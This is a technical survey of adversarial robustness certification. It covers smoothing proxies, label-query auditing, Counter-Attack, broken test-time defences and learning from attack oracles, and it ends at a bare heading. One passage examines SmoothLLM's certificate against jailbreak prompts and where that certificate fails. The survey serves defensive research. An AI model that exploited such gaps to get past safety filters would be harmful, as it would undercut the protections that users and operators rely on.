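Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, avoid this problem for randomised smoothing. Their method, ProxC, calibrates a low-compute proxy against smoothing certificates, and its guarantee still holds for altered inputs. The proxy only checks whether the network's score for the predicted class exceeds a threshold λ, so it is not an attack.

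Let x be the original input and x̃ an altered version at most a distance r away. The proxy makes a false approval if it approves x̃ even though x̃ gets a different class from x. ProxC keeps the average rate of false approvals below a chosen α, such as 5%, even if an attacker picks the worst x̃ for each x.

If smoothing certifies x at radius r, no x̃ within r has a different class, so only uncertified inputs can cause a false approval. Smoothing can identify these inputs in the calibration sample, where the original inputs are known.

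The other fact concerns the proxy, which adds random noise to an input before computing the score. The noise clouds around x and x̃ overlap, so an attacker can raise the chance of approval only from p to at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ)

This formula is concave in p, so it also bounds the average over inputs. ProxC therefore uses a stricter target rate on unaltered inputs, Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ), which an attacker can raise to at most α. With α = 5%, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, the stricter rate is 2.7%.

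Calibration and use then work as follows:

1. Run smoothing on each of n unaltered calibration inputs, typically 200 to 500, and note which ones it does not certify.
2. Add noise once to each input and record the score of its predicted class.
3. Find the lowest λ for which (1 + number of uncertified inputs scoring above λ) / (n + 1) is no more than the stricter rate.
4. For a new input, take the most common class among 50 noisy copies as its label. Add noise once more, and approve the input if the score of that class exceeds λ.

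With 499 calibration inputs and a stricter rate of 2.7%, at most 12 uncertified inputs may score above λ. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the new input, whose result is unknown. Calibration can be done without knowing the inputs' correct labels.

On ImageNet, with a standard ResNet-50 network and r = 0.14 in L2, the results were:

| Method | Certified ratio | Forward passes to certify | Forward passes including the label |
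|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | 70.06% | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| ProxC alone | 56.11% | 1 | 51 |
| ProxC, with smoothing for inputs it rejects | 72.35% | 779 on average | 829 on average |

The certified ratio is the share of inputs that a method approves. ProxC's 56.11% includes 2.29% that smoothing did not certify, which is why the combined method approves more inputs than smoothing alone. Those extra approvals could be correct, because smoothing may fail to certify a robust input.

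The gap between ProxC and smoothing widens at larger radii. At r = 0.5, ProxC approves 29.01% of the images and smoothing certifies 54.65%. At r = 0.75, ProxC approves none, while smoothing still certifies 45.54%. The stricter rate shrinks quickly as r grows. At r = 0.5 it is only 0.41%, so calibration needs at least 244 inputs before the proxy can approve anything. The combined method also saves less time as r grows, because the proxy rejects more inputs, which smoothing then has to check. At r = 0.5, it is only 1.3 times as fast as smoothing alone.

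Zargarbashi and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 images altered by an attack designed for smoothed classifiers. The average false approval rate stayed below 2% at every radius, where the limit was 5%. Since the attack is heuristic, the proof is stronger evidence than this test.

Their results show that a marginal guarantee can hide differences between classes. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images at r = 0.12, the proxy approved 47.0% of the images, but smoothing had not certified 5.95% of those approved. This share was 12.4% for deer and 3.8% for ships. The uncertified approvals were concentrated among scores just above the threshold. An attacker who can choose the original inputs, as well as how to alter them, could favour inputs with such scores, and the guarantee doesn't cover this. Separate thresholds for each class would help but need more calibration inputs.

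An attack could in principle be the proxy. The rule "approve if the attack distance from the noisy input exceeds λ" becomes stricter as λ rises, which is the main property the proof requires. But each attack takes hundreds of forward and backward passes, so much of the computational saving would disappear. Zargarbashi and colleagues also tested only the score threshold.

### Certification from labels alone

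Conformal calibration requires a solver or another certificate for the sample. In *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) study what an outside auditor can establish without one. The auditor can submit any input to a "label query oracle", which returns the class that the classifier assigns, unlike the oracles that return the true label or a robustness verdict. The auditor doesn't know the classifier but knows which family it belongs to, for example that it is linear.

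An auditor wants to estimate the share of inputs that a classifier gets wrong or on which it isn't robust. Random sampling is enough to estimate ordinary errors. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 random labelled inputs give an estimate within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, for any data distribution. Estimating robustness is harder because the auditor must also decide, for each sampled input, whether the classifier assigns a different class to any point in the surrounding ball. A family of classifiers is certifiable if a limited number of queries is always enough to make the estimate.

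Linear classifiers in the plane can be certified under L1. The L1 ball is a diamond, and any straight line that separates part of it from the centre also separates at least one of the four corners from the centre. If the centre and all four corners have the same class, so does the whole diamond. Checking one input therefore takes five queries, and checking the whole sample takes 3,690.

Ashtiani and colleagues prove that, under L2, auditors that don't use randomness cannot certify the same family of linear classifiers. They leave the randomized case open. A disc has no corners, so a line can cut off a sliver between any two queried points on its edge. However many queries the auditor makes, the answers can fit both a classifier whose boundary just cuts the disc and one whose boundary just misses it. The difficulty comes entirely from the auditor's limited access, since anyone who knows the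 weights of a linear classifier can compute its L2 boundary distance with a one-line formula.

The auditor can succeed under tolerant certification, which allows any answer between the non-robust share at radius 1 and the share at radius 1 + γ, apart from sampling error. With γ = 0.1, a regular octagon fits between the circles of radius 1 and 1.1. If all eight corners have the same class as the centre, the classifier is robust at radius 1. Any corner with a different class is an adversarial example at radius 1.1. With γ = 0.01, the polygon needs 23 corners.

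Tolerance doesn't always help. For example, each classifier in one family assigns a single point of the plane to class 1 and everything else to class 0. The auditor could query a million points in the disc and still not know whether the class 1 point is inside. The earlier example had the same problem, with a disc hidden from the attack instead of a point.

| Family of classifiers | Ball of radius 1 | Certifiable? | Queries per input |
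|---|---|---|---|
| linear | L1 | yes | 5 |
| linear | L2 | no, without randomness | no limit |
| linear | L2, with 10% tolerance | yes | 9 |
| one special point | L2, with or without tolerance | no | no limit |

In the certifiable cases, the auditor queries what Ashtiani and colleagues call a witness set, a set of points whose labels determine whether any given classifier in the family is robust at x. A finite witness set exists if every region that a classifier in the family can cut out of the ball contains one of finitely many smallest regions, because the auditor then needs only one query in each. For lines and the diamond, the smallest regions are the corners. For lines and the disc, every point on the edge is a smallest region, and for the family with one special point, every point in the ball is.

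If an attack fixes all its queries in advance and never misses an adversarial example, its queries form a witness set, so running the attack certifies the classifier. Gradient attacks meet neither condition, because they choose each step from the last result and can miss adversarial examples. Neural networks are closer to the family with one special point than to linear classifiers, because a large ReLU network can give a tiny region its own class. For such networks, an auditor with only label queries would need a further assumption that rules out tiny regions.

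### When the guarantee rests on a fitted curve

Another way to obtain a probability is to fit a model of how often attacks succeed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) does this for SmoothLLM, which defends language models against prompts designed to bypass their safety training. SmoothLLM makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt, runs the language model on each, and uses a majority vote to decide which kind of answer to return.

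SmoothLLM's original certificate assumes that a harmful prompt always fails once at least k characters of its adversarial part have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that the success rate of altered prompts fell gradually and did not drop to zero. They therefore assume only that a prompt with at least k changed characters fails with at least a stated probability, such as 95%. To choose k, they fit an exponential curve to the measured success rates and find where it falls to 5%. In their main example this happens at about 5.5 characters, so k is 6.

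The rest is ordinary probability. If each altered copy is safe with probability at least a, and the copies are independent, the chance that at least half of N copies are safe is at least

Σ C(N, t) · aᵗ · (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

With the settings in their example, a is about 0.93, and ten copies give a probability above 99.99%.

This number depends on the fitted curve, so a poor fit makes it wrong. A conformal guarantee, by contrast, uses ranks and needs no model of the errors. Kumarappan and Mehrotra warn that the curve may not hold for other attacks or models. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models and assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence. They also note that a stronger attack would need a larger k, so the certificate depends on the attack even though its result is a probability.

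Another problem is that the curve shows an average over many prompts, while the formula needs the success rate for the particular prompt. Suppose 5% of harmful prompts survive every alteration and the other 95% survive none. The average success rate is still 5%, but voting can't help against the prompts that always survive, so the defence stops about 95% of harmful prompts however many copies it makes.

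## Can a classifier check its own robustness by attacking each input it receives?

A guarantee that holds on average over inputs can fail when an adversary chooses them. Counter-Attack, a proof of concept by Marro and Lombardi, instead checks every input as it arrives. It runs an attack on x and compares the attack distance with a chosen radius:

- If d_A(x) > ε, the system returns the class f(x).
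- Otherwise, it flags x.

The system either rejects a flagged input or sends it to a slower but more robust classifier, which may be a person. The rule depends only on how close x lies to the boundary and doesn't determine whether anyone has altered x.

### The guarantee with an exact attack

Suppose an adversary changes x into x′, with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x). Distance is symmetric and f assigns the two inputs different classes, so x is an adversarial example for x′ within distance ε. An exact attack on x′ therefore returns a distance of at most ε, and Counter-Attack flags x′.

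In the printed theorem, attacks with a radius "greater than or equal to" ε fail, but the proof supports radii of at most ε. Marro and Lombardi use the proof's range later in the paper, where they note that no unflagged adversarial example exists for radii up to ε.

In the half-plane and disc example with L2 distance and ε = 0.1, every point of the disc is within 0.05 of class A, so Counter-Attack flags the whole disc, including the origin's nearest adversarial example at (0, 0.35). It also flags a ring of class A points around the disc and the strip from x₁ = 0.9 to x₁ = 1.1. But (1.11, 0) is 0.11 from class A, so the system accepts it and returns class B. An adversary who starts at the origin now has to move more than 1.10 instead of 0.35, because an adversarial example must lie more than ε past the boundary at x₁ = 1 to be accepted.

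If Counter-Attack accepts the original input too, the adversary always has to move more than 2ε. Otherwise the point halfway between x and x′ would lie within ε of both and would need to have both classes. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses this argument to turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that works at ε. (The theorem covers any metric, but the proof needs a permitted input at the halfway point, which a coarse input space may lack.)

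The guarantee extends to other norms because a limit on a change in one norm implies a limit in another. With n input coordinates and a check in L_p at radius ε, changes measured in L_r also fail up to these radii:

- ε, if r is smaller than p
- ε / n^(1/p − 1/r), if r is larger than p

For a 784-pixel image and a check in L2 at 1.4, this gives 1.4 in L1 and 1.4/28 = 0.05 in L∞.

Counter-Attack doesn't guarantee that its answers are correct. If the classifier assigns the same wrong class to x and everything near it, the system accepts x and returns that class. An adversary can also cause inputs to be flagged. For example, an input 0.15 from the boundary passes the check at ε = 0.1, but moving it 0.05 toward the boundary gets it flagged. This doesn't cause a wrong answer, but it adds work for whoever handles the flagged inputs.

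### How many inputs get flagged

If the attack is exact, the system accepts an input only if the classifier is locally robust there. The share of unaltered inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly is therefore the robust accuracy at ε.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) tests a CIFAR-10 model that classifies about 88% of the images correctly. APGD reduces its accuracy to 63.7% at an L∞ radius of 8/255. Since 63.7% is an upper bound on robust accuracy, for at least 24 of every 100 unaltered images, an exact Counter-Attack would flag the image even though the model classifies it correctly. A network with ordinary training often has robust accuracy close to zero at this radius, in which case Counter-Attack would flag nearly every image. Marro and Lombardi therefore recommend Counter-Attack as a complement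 to robust training.

The share of accepted inputs and the share of correct answers need separate figures. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) reports both for a certifier. The certified rate is the share of inputs certified as robust, and verified robust accuracy is the share both certified as robust and classified correctly. If the system flags every uncertified input, the share it flags is one minus the certified rate.

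Tramèr showed that any detector that works at radius ε can be turned into a classifier that is robust at radius ε/2. When the detector rejects an input, the classifier searches within ε/2 for an input that the detector accepts and returns that input's class. The search may take far too long to be practical, but if we ignore computing time, the option to reject inputs increases the robust radius by at most a factor of two.

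Tramèr used this to check the published claims for 14 detectors. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have 75% robust accuracy at an L2 radius of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Most of these detectors had been tested only against attacks that ignored the detector, so the claims were probably wrong.

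### Attack and defence in the polynomial hierarchy

Marro and Lombardi designed Counter-Attack to make a point about computational complexity. NP contains questions of the form "is there a y that passes this quick test?" The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, Σ₂ᴾ, contains questions of the form "is there a y such that every z passes this quick test?" Most complexity theorists believe that the hardest questions in Σ₂ᴾ would still be hard for a program that could look up the answer to any NP question.

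| Task | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a ReLU network at x | Is there an x′ within ε with a different class? | NP-complete |
| Make the network robust at x | Are there valid weights for which every x′ within ε has the same class as x? | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Run Counter-Attack on x | Is there an x′ within ε with a different class? | NP-complete |
| Evade Counter-Attack from beyond ε | Is there an x′ with a different class from x, such that every x″ within ε of x′ has the same class as x′? | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

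Without Counter-Attack, the defender has the harder problem. With it, the adversary does.

The proof for robust training starts from a logical formula with two groups of variables, a and b. Deciding whether some choice of a makes the formula false for every choice of b is a known Σ₂ᴾ-complete problem. The construction reuses the cube from the 3SAT proof but stores a in the network's weights and only b in the input. Weights that make the network robust at the centre then exist exactly when such a choice of a exists. The problem has to specify which weights are valid, because a network whose weights are all zero is robust everywhere.

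For evading Counter-Attack, the proof puts both groups of variables into the input:

1. Each coordinate runs from 0 to 1. Whether it lies in the lower or upper half gives the value of a variable in a, and the quarter within that half gives the value of a variable in b.
2. The original input is the centre of the cube, in class 1. The adversary may move anywhere in the cube and needs a point of class 0, where the formula is false.
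3. Counter-Attack checks a radius between ¼ and ½, such as 0.3. From a corner of the cube, this reaches both quarters of the nearer half in every coordinate, but never the other half.

The adversary therefore fixes a by choosing a corner, and the check covers every b. An unflagged adversarial example exists exactly when some a makes the formula false for every b.

### What worst-case hardness predicts

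Marro and Lombardi think the difficulty of robust training helps explain why new attacks keep breaking defences. They point out that logic problems with this extra "for every" are also much harder in practice than ordinary NP problems. This makes the explanation plausible, but these proofs also concern networks built to be difficult.

Worst-case hardness may give little protection in practice. Finding an adversarial example is NP-complete, yet gradient attacks find them for most undefended image classifiers. Evading Counter-Attack could be just as easy on typical networks, even though it is harder in the worst case. For a linear classifier, both the check and the evasion take one line of arithmetic.

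Marro and Lombardi expect evasion to be easy when the adversary's radius is much larger than ε, because the adversary can then move well past the boundary, as with the point (1.11, 0). They also prove that the adversary's problem is never more than one level above the problem of running the classifier, so no other design could achieve a larger gap by this measure. The comparison also ignores how often each problem has to be solved. A developer trains a network once, but Counter-Attack has to solve an NP-complete problem for every input.

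### Inputs that fool the oracle

If the system checks its inputs with a heuristic attack, an adversary can look for an adversarial example x′ on which that attack fails. Suppose the scores in the disc are constant. A gradient attack that starts at (0, 0.35) never moves, so it returns an infinite distance and the system accepts the input as class B, although the adversary has moved only 0.35 from the origin. The guarantee for radii up to ε can fail in the same way.

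The complexity advantage also disappears if the heuristic attack is fast and deterministic, because anyone can quickly test a proposed x′ by running the whole system on it. Finding an evading input is again an NP problem, as it is for the undefended network.

An earlier, heuristic version of this idea appears in *Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2021). Its detector flags inputs that are easy to attack as adversarial, because most attacks stop just past the decision boundary. On MNIST, the average CLEVER score, an estimate of robustness, was 3.56 for ordinary images and 0.026 for adversarial examples made with BIM. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 0.39 for ordinary images and 0.27 for examples made with the fast gradient sign method, so the separation depends heavily on the attack. Computing one untargeted score took 450 seconds for an MNIST image and 1,150 for a CIFAR-10 image,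 so the detector instead counts the iterations an attack needs to succeed.

An adversary can respond by moving the input further past the boundary. Zhao and colleagues therefore add adversarial training and a second detector for large changes. They report that the success rate of their own adaptive attacks then falls to 0% on both datasets.

*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) flags an input if random noise changes the prediction too much or if an attack needs too many steps to reach the boundary. The second rule is the reverse of Counter-Attack's. It relies on the observation that real images lie only a few steps from another class, while adversarial examples that withstand noise usually lie much farther from one.

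Tramèr and colleagues looked for points between these two extremes. They made an adversarial example x′ far past the boundary and then searched the line between it and the original x:

1. If the current point withstands noise but lies too many steps from the boundary, move toward x.
2. If it lies close enough to the boundary but doesn't withstand noise, move toward x′.
3. If it passes both checks, stop. If it fails both, start again with a new x′.

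This reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, without a single detection. The detector's own attack did not take the sign of the gradient, so the length of each step depended on the size of the gradient, which can vary from about 1 to below 0.00001. The number of steps was therefore a poor measure of distance.

A proof-based oracle can also fail if its code contains a mistake. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) examines an earlier program that certifies each output from the gaps between class scores. If all the scores were equal, the program certified the output at any radius, even though such an input lies on the border between all the classes. An adversary with access to the network could find such an input by gradient descent, as Tobler and colleagues did for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10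 models.

Tobler and colleagues also found that someone who supplies a network can mislead the certifier. They repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which left the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported 98.42% verified robust accuracy on MNIST at an L2 radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it had certified, out of 10,000 test images. Their replacement certifier has a machine-checked proof that covers the code itself, though some floating-point issues remain.

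### Test-time defences before and after 2022

Counter-Attack belongs to a larger group of defences that do extra computation for each input. Most of them alter the input or the network and then return an answer, instead of flagging anything. Croce and colleagues re-evaluated nine such defences on CIFAR-10 and found lower robust accuracy than reported for every one. The table shows six of them, at an L∞ radius of 8/255:

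| What the defence does | Time compared with the underlying model | Reported robust accuracy | Re-measured | Underlying model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes features through a differential equation | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Increases confidence in the predicted class | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Runs PGD against all classes at once | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Denoises the image with a generative model | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
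| Adjusts the image using a contrastive loss | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Adjusts the image using a self-supervised loss | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

Four of the nine defences made an already robust model weaker. The defence most similar to Counter-Attack runs PGD on every input. It attacks all classes at once, on the expectation that wrongly classified images have larger gradients and so will be the main ones moved back to the correct class. It takes 21 forward and 20 backward passes per image, but it did not clearly improve any of the three models that Croce and colleagues tried.

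The defence that increases confidence can't improve robustness, even in principle. It moves the input in a direction that supports the class already predicted, so the prediction stays the same apart from rare numerical accidents. The reported robustness was higher because the defence flattened the loss, which hinders attacks that use scores. An attack that used only labels gave the same figure, 66.6%, with and without the defence.

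Some of the original evaluations also misused AutoAttack by running it on the underlying model and feeding its outputs to the defended one. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, so most of these outputs were unaltered. On the differential-equation defence, robust accuracy was 60.9% with AutoAttack's outputs and 52.2% with APGD's.

This shows that extra computation can make a defence harder to evaluate without making it more robust. It doesn't contradict the theorem about exact attacks, because these defences have no comparable proof.

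*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more computation helps models that reason in text before answering. The extra computation improved robustness to altered images mainly when the model was already fairly robust. One vision-language model gained little until the researchers made its image encoder more robust. Counter-Attack similarly depends on the underlying classifier, because its flagging rate falls only as that classifier becomes more robust.

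*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning can make small open models more robust, but consistently makes them less robust if the adversary can access the intermediate reasoning steps.

### What the check costs

An exact check is usually too slow for live use. Marro and Lombardi's experiment with the exact solver took about 1.1 processor-core hours per case, averaged over all their images and networks and including test runs. The faster group of heuristic attack settings took roughly 0.7 seconds per case on a desktop computer. Counter-Attack needs only a yes/no answer at ε, which is easier than computing the exact distance, but Tjeng and colleagues still needed from a few seconds to about two minutes per MNIST image to get such an answer, depending on how the network was trained.

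A system can keep the guarantee with less computation if it accepts only inputs that it has proved robust at ε. It can first run a fast attack and flag the input if the attack succeeds within ε. If the attack fails, a lower-bound method can try to prove robustness at ε. The system then sends the remaining inputs to an exact solver and flags any that the solver cannot prove robust within the time limit. The earlier argument still applies, because an adversarial example within ε of the original cannot be proved robust at ε. However, the system also flags some robust inputs.

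Networks designed for certification can make this check almost free. Brau and colleagues describe networks with a known Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the scores can change as the input moves. In L2, the prediction can't change within a distance of

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

If L = 1 and the two scores differ by 0.5, this distance is 0.35. A system that flags inputs with a certified distance of ε or less would accept this input at ε = 0.3 and flag it at ε = 0.4. The forward pass that classifies the input already computes the scores, so the certificate adds only a subtraction and a division.

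This approach moves much of the work to training. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a valid L for most standard networks, but after ordinary training the result is usually so large that the system would flag nearly every input. Developers therefore have to constrain the layers and train for large gaps between scores. Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

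Heuristic test-time defences vary widely in running time. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) adds five correction steps to SOAP, the self-supervised defence whose robust accuracy Croce and colleagues had reduced to 3.7%. This raises the time per CIFAR-10 image from 0.69 to 3.03 seconds, compared with about 40 seconds for PixelDefend. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) combines features from slightly shifted copies of an image, and the running time rises by about two thirds between the smallest and largest shifts tested.

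*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) compares defences at training time and at test time. Its test-time defence leaves training unchanged but slows every prediction and requires keeping the training set in memory. The paper recommends the training-time version when predictions must be fast or inputs have many dimensions, as images do.

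## What do methods that take a robustness oracle as given inherit from it?

Counter-Attack queries its oracle once per input. Other algorithms query a robustness oracle hundreds of times and use the answers to train a classifier or explain a decision, for example. The theorems about these algorithms usually assume that the oracle is never wrong. When a heuristic attack serves as the oracle, only some of their conclusions still hold.

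### Learning from a perfect attack oracle

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, study how to train a robust classifier when the learning algorithm doesn't know the threat model. Let U(x) be the set of allowed versions of x. It may be an ordinary ball, or something that no formula captures, such as all images that look the same as x to a person. The learner has m labelled training examples and a perfect attack oracle. In each call, it submits a predictor f and a labelled example (x, y), and the oracle either

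- confirms that f(z) = y for every z in U(x), or
- returns some z in U(x) with f(z) ≠ y.

Such an oracle always finds an adversarial example if one exists, but unlike an exact attack, it doesn't have to return the nearest one. A developer can train against several threat models at once by calling one oracle for each.

The goal is to find a predictor with low robust risk, which is the share of inputs x for which U(x) contains a point that the predictor gets wrong. The basic results assume that some predictor in the chosen family has zero robust risk.

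### Littlestone dimension

The number of oracle calls depends on the Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner in the following game. The opponent shows the learner one point at a time, and the learner predicts its class. The opponent may declare any prediction wrong, as long as at least one predictor in the family agrees with all the answers so far.

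For example, eight classifiers, numbered 1 to 8, label the whole numbers from 1 to 9. Classifier t assigns "+" to every number up to t and "−" to the rest. The opponent shows the number 5. Classifiers 5 to 8 assign it "+" and classifiers 1 to 4 assign it "−", so the opponent can call either prediction wrong and still have four classifiers that agree with its answer. It can repeat this with those four classifiers and then with the remaining two, forcing three mistakes in total. A learner that always follows the majority of the remaining classifiers makes at most three mistakes, because each one rules out at least half of them. The Littlestone dimension of this family is therefore 3.

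If the threshold can be any real number, the opponent can always pick a point between two remaining thresholds, so the dimension is infinite. Yet thresholds are among the easiest classifiers to learn from random examples. Their VC dimension, the usual measure of how many examples a learner needs, is 1.

### CycleRobust

The simplest algorithm of Montasser and colleagues, CycleRobust, combines the oracle with an online learner, which updates its predictor after each mistake:

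1. Start with the online learner's initial predictor.
2. Go through the training examples in order, and ask the oracle about the current predictor at each one.
3. If the oracle returns a point z for the example (x, y), tell the online learner that z has class y, and continue with the updated predictor.
4. Repeat until the oracle finds nothing in a complete pass.

Suppose the training examples are 1, with class "+", and 9, with class "−". The threat model, which the learner doesn't know, lets an adversary change 1 to 2 and change 9 to any number from 3 to 8. The online learner follows the majority and resolves ties in favour of "+":

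| Pass | Predictor at the start | Oracle's answer for 1 | Oracle's answer for 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "+" up to 5 | robust | 5 is wrong |
| 2 | "+" up to 3 | robust | 3 is wrong |
| 3 | "+" up to 2 | robust | robust |

After six calls, the learner has found the only classifier in the family that is robust at both examples.

The best online learner makes at most L mistakes, where L is the Littlestone dimension, so at most L passes contain a mistake. Montasser and colleagues give the maximum number of calls as m·L, but the final pass, which has no mistakes, can add another m calls.

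A predictor that is robust on the training examples might still fail on new ones. The proof that this rarely happens uses the fact that the final predictor depends on at most L training examples, those at which the oracle found a mistake. Running CycleRobust on these alone would produce the same predictor, provided that the oracle always answers the same question in the same way. The remaining examples therefore act as a test set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust risk is at most

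2 · (L ln 4 + ln(1/δ)) / (m − 2L)

For L = 3, a training set of 293 examples is enough for a robust risk of at most 5% with 95% confidence, and CycleRobust needs at most 1,172 oracle calls.

A more elaborate algorithm in the same paper needs a number of training examples that doesn't depend on L, but the number of oracle calls it makes grows exponentially with the VC dimension. It also calls the oracle on predictors outside the original family, so the oracle must be able to attack those too. If no predictor in the family is perfectly robust, a version based on weighted voting guarantees a robust risk of at most about twice the lowest in the family. Getting close to the lowest risk, rather than twice it, takes a number of calls exponential in m, because the method tries every subset of the training set.

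### How many calls are unavoidable

The example with the numbers 1 and 9 follows the construction that Montasser and colleagues use for their lower bound. Each threshold t defines a different threat model, in which 1 can become any number up to t and 9 can become any number above t. To be robust, the learner has to find out which t applies. More training examples don't help, because they are all copies of the same two.

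If a family contains T thresholds, then under some threat model every learner must make at least ½ log₂(T − 1) calls. A family of 1,025 thresholds has a Littlestone dimension of 10, so the bound is five calls. The proved minimum for families in general is much weaker, only about two calls for a Littlestone dimension of a million. The paper's summary table lists a minimum proportional to the Littlestone dimension, but the proof of that bound covers only thresholds.

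For a family with infinite Littlestone dimension, such as thresholds on the real line, no fixed number of calls to the oracle is always enough, even if the oracle is perfect. A learner that instead has an explicit description of the threat model U needs only the family's VC dimension to be finite, as the same three researchers had shown in 2019.

### When the attacker misses examples

A perfect oracle is usually infeasible, even for simple threat models. Suppose CycleRobust uses an attack that searches at most five steps from the training input. In the first pass, the attack finds the mistake at 5, four steps from 9. In the second, it misses the mistake at 3, six steps from 9, so CycleRobust stops with the predictor that assigns "+" up to 3. The attack never succeeds against this predictor, but if 1 and 9 are equally common, the predictor's robust risk is 50%.

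The update in the first pass was still correct, because the predictor did get 5 wrong. The number of updates also stays within L. The only mistake was the decision to stop, which was the only step that relied on the attack's failure.

For an imperfect attacker A, Montasser and colleagues replace the robust risk with the error relative to A:

err_A(f) = probability that f misclassifies the point that A returns for a random example (x, y)

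This is the surrogate risk of Uesato and colleagues, with a loss of 1 for each misclassified point.

The algorithm for this setting uses A to attack the current predictor at one new training example after another, and updates the predictor whenever A succeeds. It stops when a predictor has survived enough attacks in a row. With L = 3, the online learner produces at most four predictors. A predictor that A can fool on more than 5% of examples has at most about a 1.1% chance of surviving 88 consecutive attacks, so the chance that any of the four does so is below 5%. The procedure takes at most 352 attacks. As before, the guarantee assumes that some predictor in the family withstands every attack by A.

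A low err_A is the learning-theory counterpart of an oracle-relative certificate. It means that the attack A will rarely find adversarial examples for new inputs from the same distribution or in later runs, but it doesn't rule out adversarial examples that A can't find.

The 88 failures are a sample of how A performs against this predictor, so they predict A's success rate in later runs only if A doesn't change. Montasser and colleagues point out that a stronger attack could succeed far more often. In the example, an attack that searches six steps away instead of five raises the error from 0% to 50%.

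Adversarial training has a similar structure, but Montasser and colleagues knew of no proof that it makes classifiers robust on new inputs, even to the attack used in training. They cite experiments in which networks trained against PGD did not withstand it on new inputs.

One of their guarantees does hold when the attacker changes. If the developer sees every successful attack, learns the correct label and updates the predictor each time, there will be at most L successful attacks, however the attacker behaves. For the family of eight classifiers, L is three. The proof uses only the number of successful attacks, so it supports no conclusion from failed ones. The successes can also come at any time, so a long period without one is no evidence that there will be no more.

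### Comparing a predictor with the truth

The perfect attack oracle compares the classifier's prediction on each altered input with the label of the original input. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the error-region definition, where an altered input counts as adversarial only if the classifier's prediction differs from that input's own true label. Its local equivalence query oracle checks whether the predictor f agrees with the true classifier c everywhere within distance λ of a training input. If they disagree anywhere in that region, the oracle returns a point where they differ.

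| Oracle | Compares f(z) with | Information it needs besides f |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness oracle | f(x) | none |
| Perfect attack oracle | the label y of x | the label of x |
| Local equivalence query | c(z) | the true class of every nearby input |

The difference matters when an allowed change alters the true class. The perfect attack oracle then returns a point with the wrong label, and Gourdeau and colleagues warn that training on such points could reduce ordinary accuracy.

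They also show what happens if the oracle searches a smaller region than the adversary. Suppose inputs are strings of bits, every training input is all zeros, and the adversary can flip three bits. There are two possible rules for the true class. One assigns class 1 exactly when the first three bits are all 1, and the other exactly when the first four are. An oracle that makes no mistakes but searches only two flips away gives the same answers under both rules, because both assign class 0 to every string it can reach. But the rules disagree on 1110 followed by zeros, which the adversary can reach. If each rule is equally likely, any learner has an expected robust risk of at least 50%, however many queries it makes.

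When the two radii are equal, learning becomes possible with at most m·L queries, plus the final clean pass. Some families need far fewer. For rules that require certain bits to have certain values, m + 2n queries are enough, where n is the number of bits. The learner starts with every possible requirement and only removes them. Removing a requirement never makes a training input fail once it has passed, so the learner doesn't have to check that input again.

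Gourdeau and colleagues expect any practical version of their oracle to be imperfect, because it would rely on an adversary that can find points where f is wrong.

### Explanations within a distance

An explanation can also rely on a robustness oracle. In logic-based explanation, which Marques-Silva surveys in *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), a set of features explains a prediction if fixing their values guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the other features take. This is hard to prove for a neural network, and in 2023 Huang and Marques-Silva put the limit at networks with a few tens of ReLU units.

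They therefore restrict the guarantee to a ball around the input. A set S of features is sufficient within distance ε if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B(x, ε) that has the same values as x on all features in S

An explanation is a sufficient set of features that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. If the classifier is locally robust at ε, the explanation is empty because no features need to be fixed. Otherwise, a set is sufficient exactly when every adversarial example in the ball changes at least one of its features. Any robustness oracle that can hold chosen features fixed can check whether a set is sufficient.

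The deletion algorithm finds an explanation with one call per feature:

1. Fix all the features.
2. Release one feature and ask the oracle whether an adversarial example now exists.
3. If it does, fix the feature again for good. If not, leave it free.
4. Go on to the next feature until none are left.

One pass is enough, because releasing more features can only make more adversarial examples available. A 784-pixel image takes 784 calls.

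### One missed example

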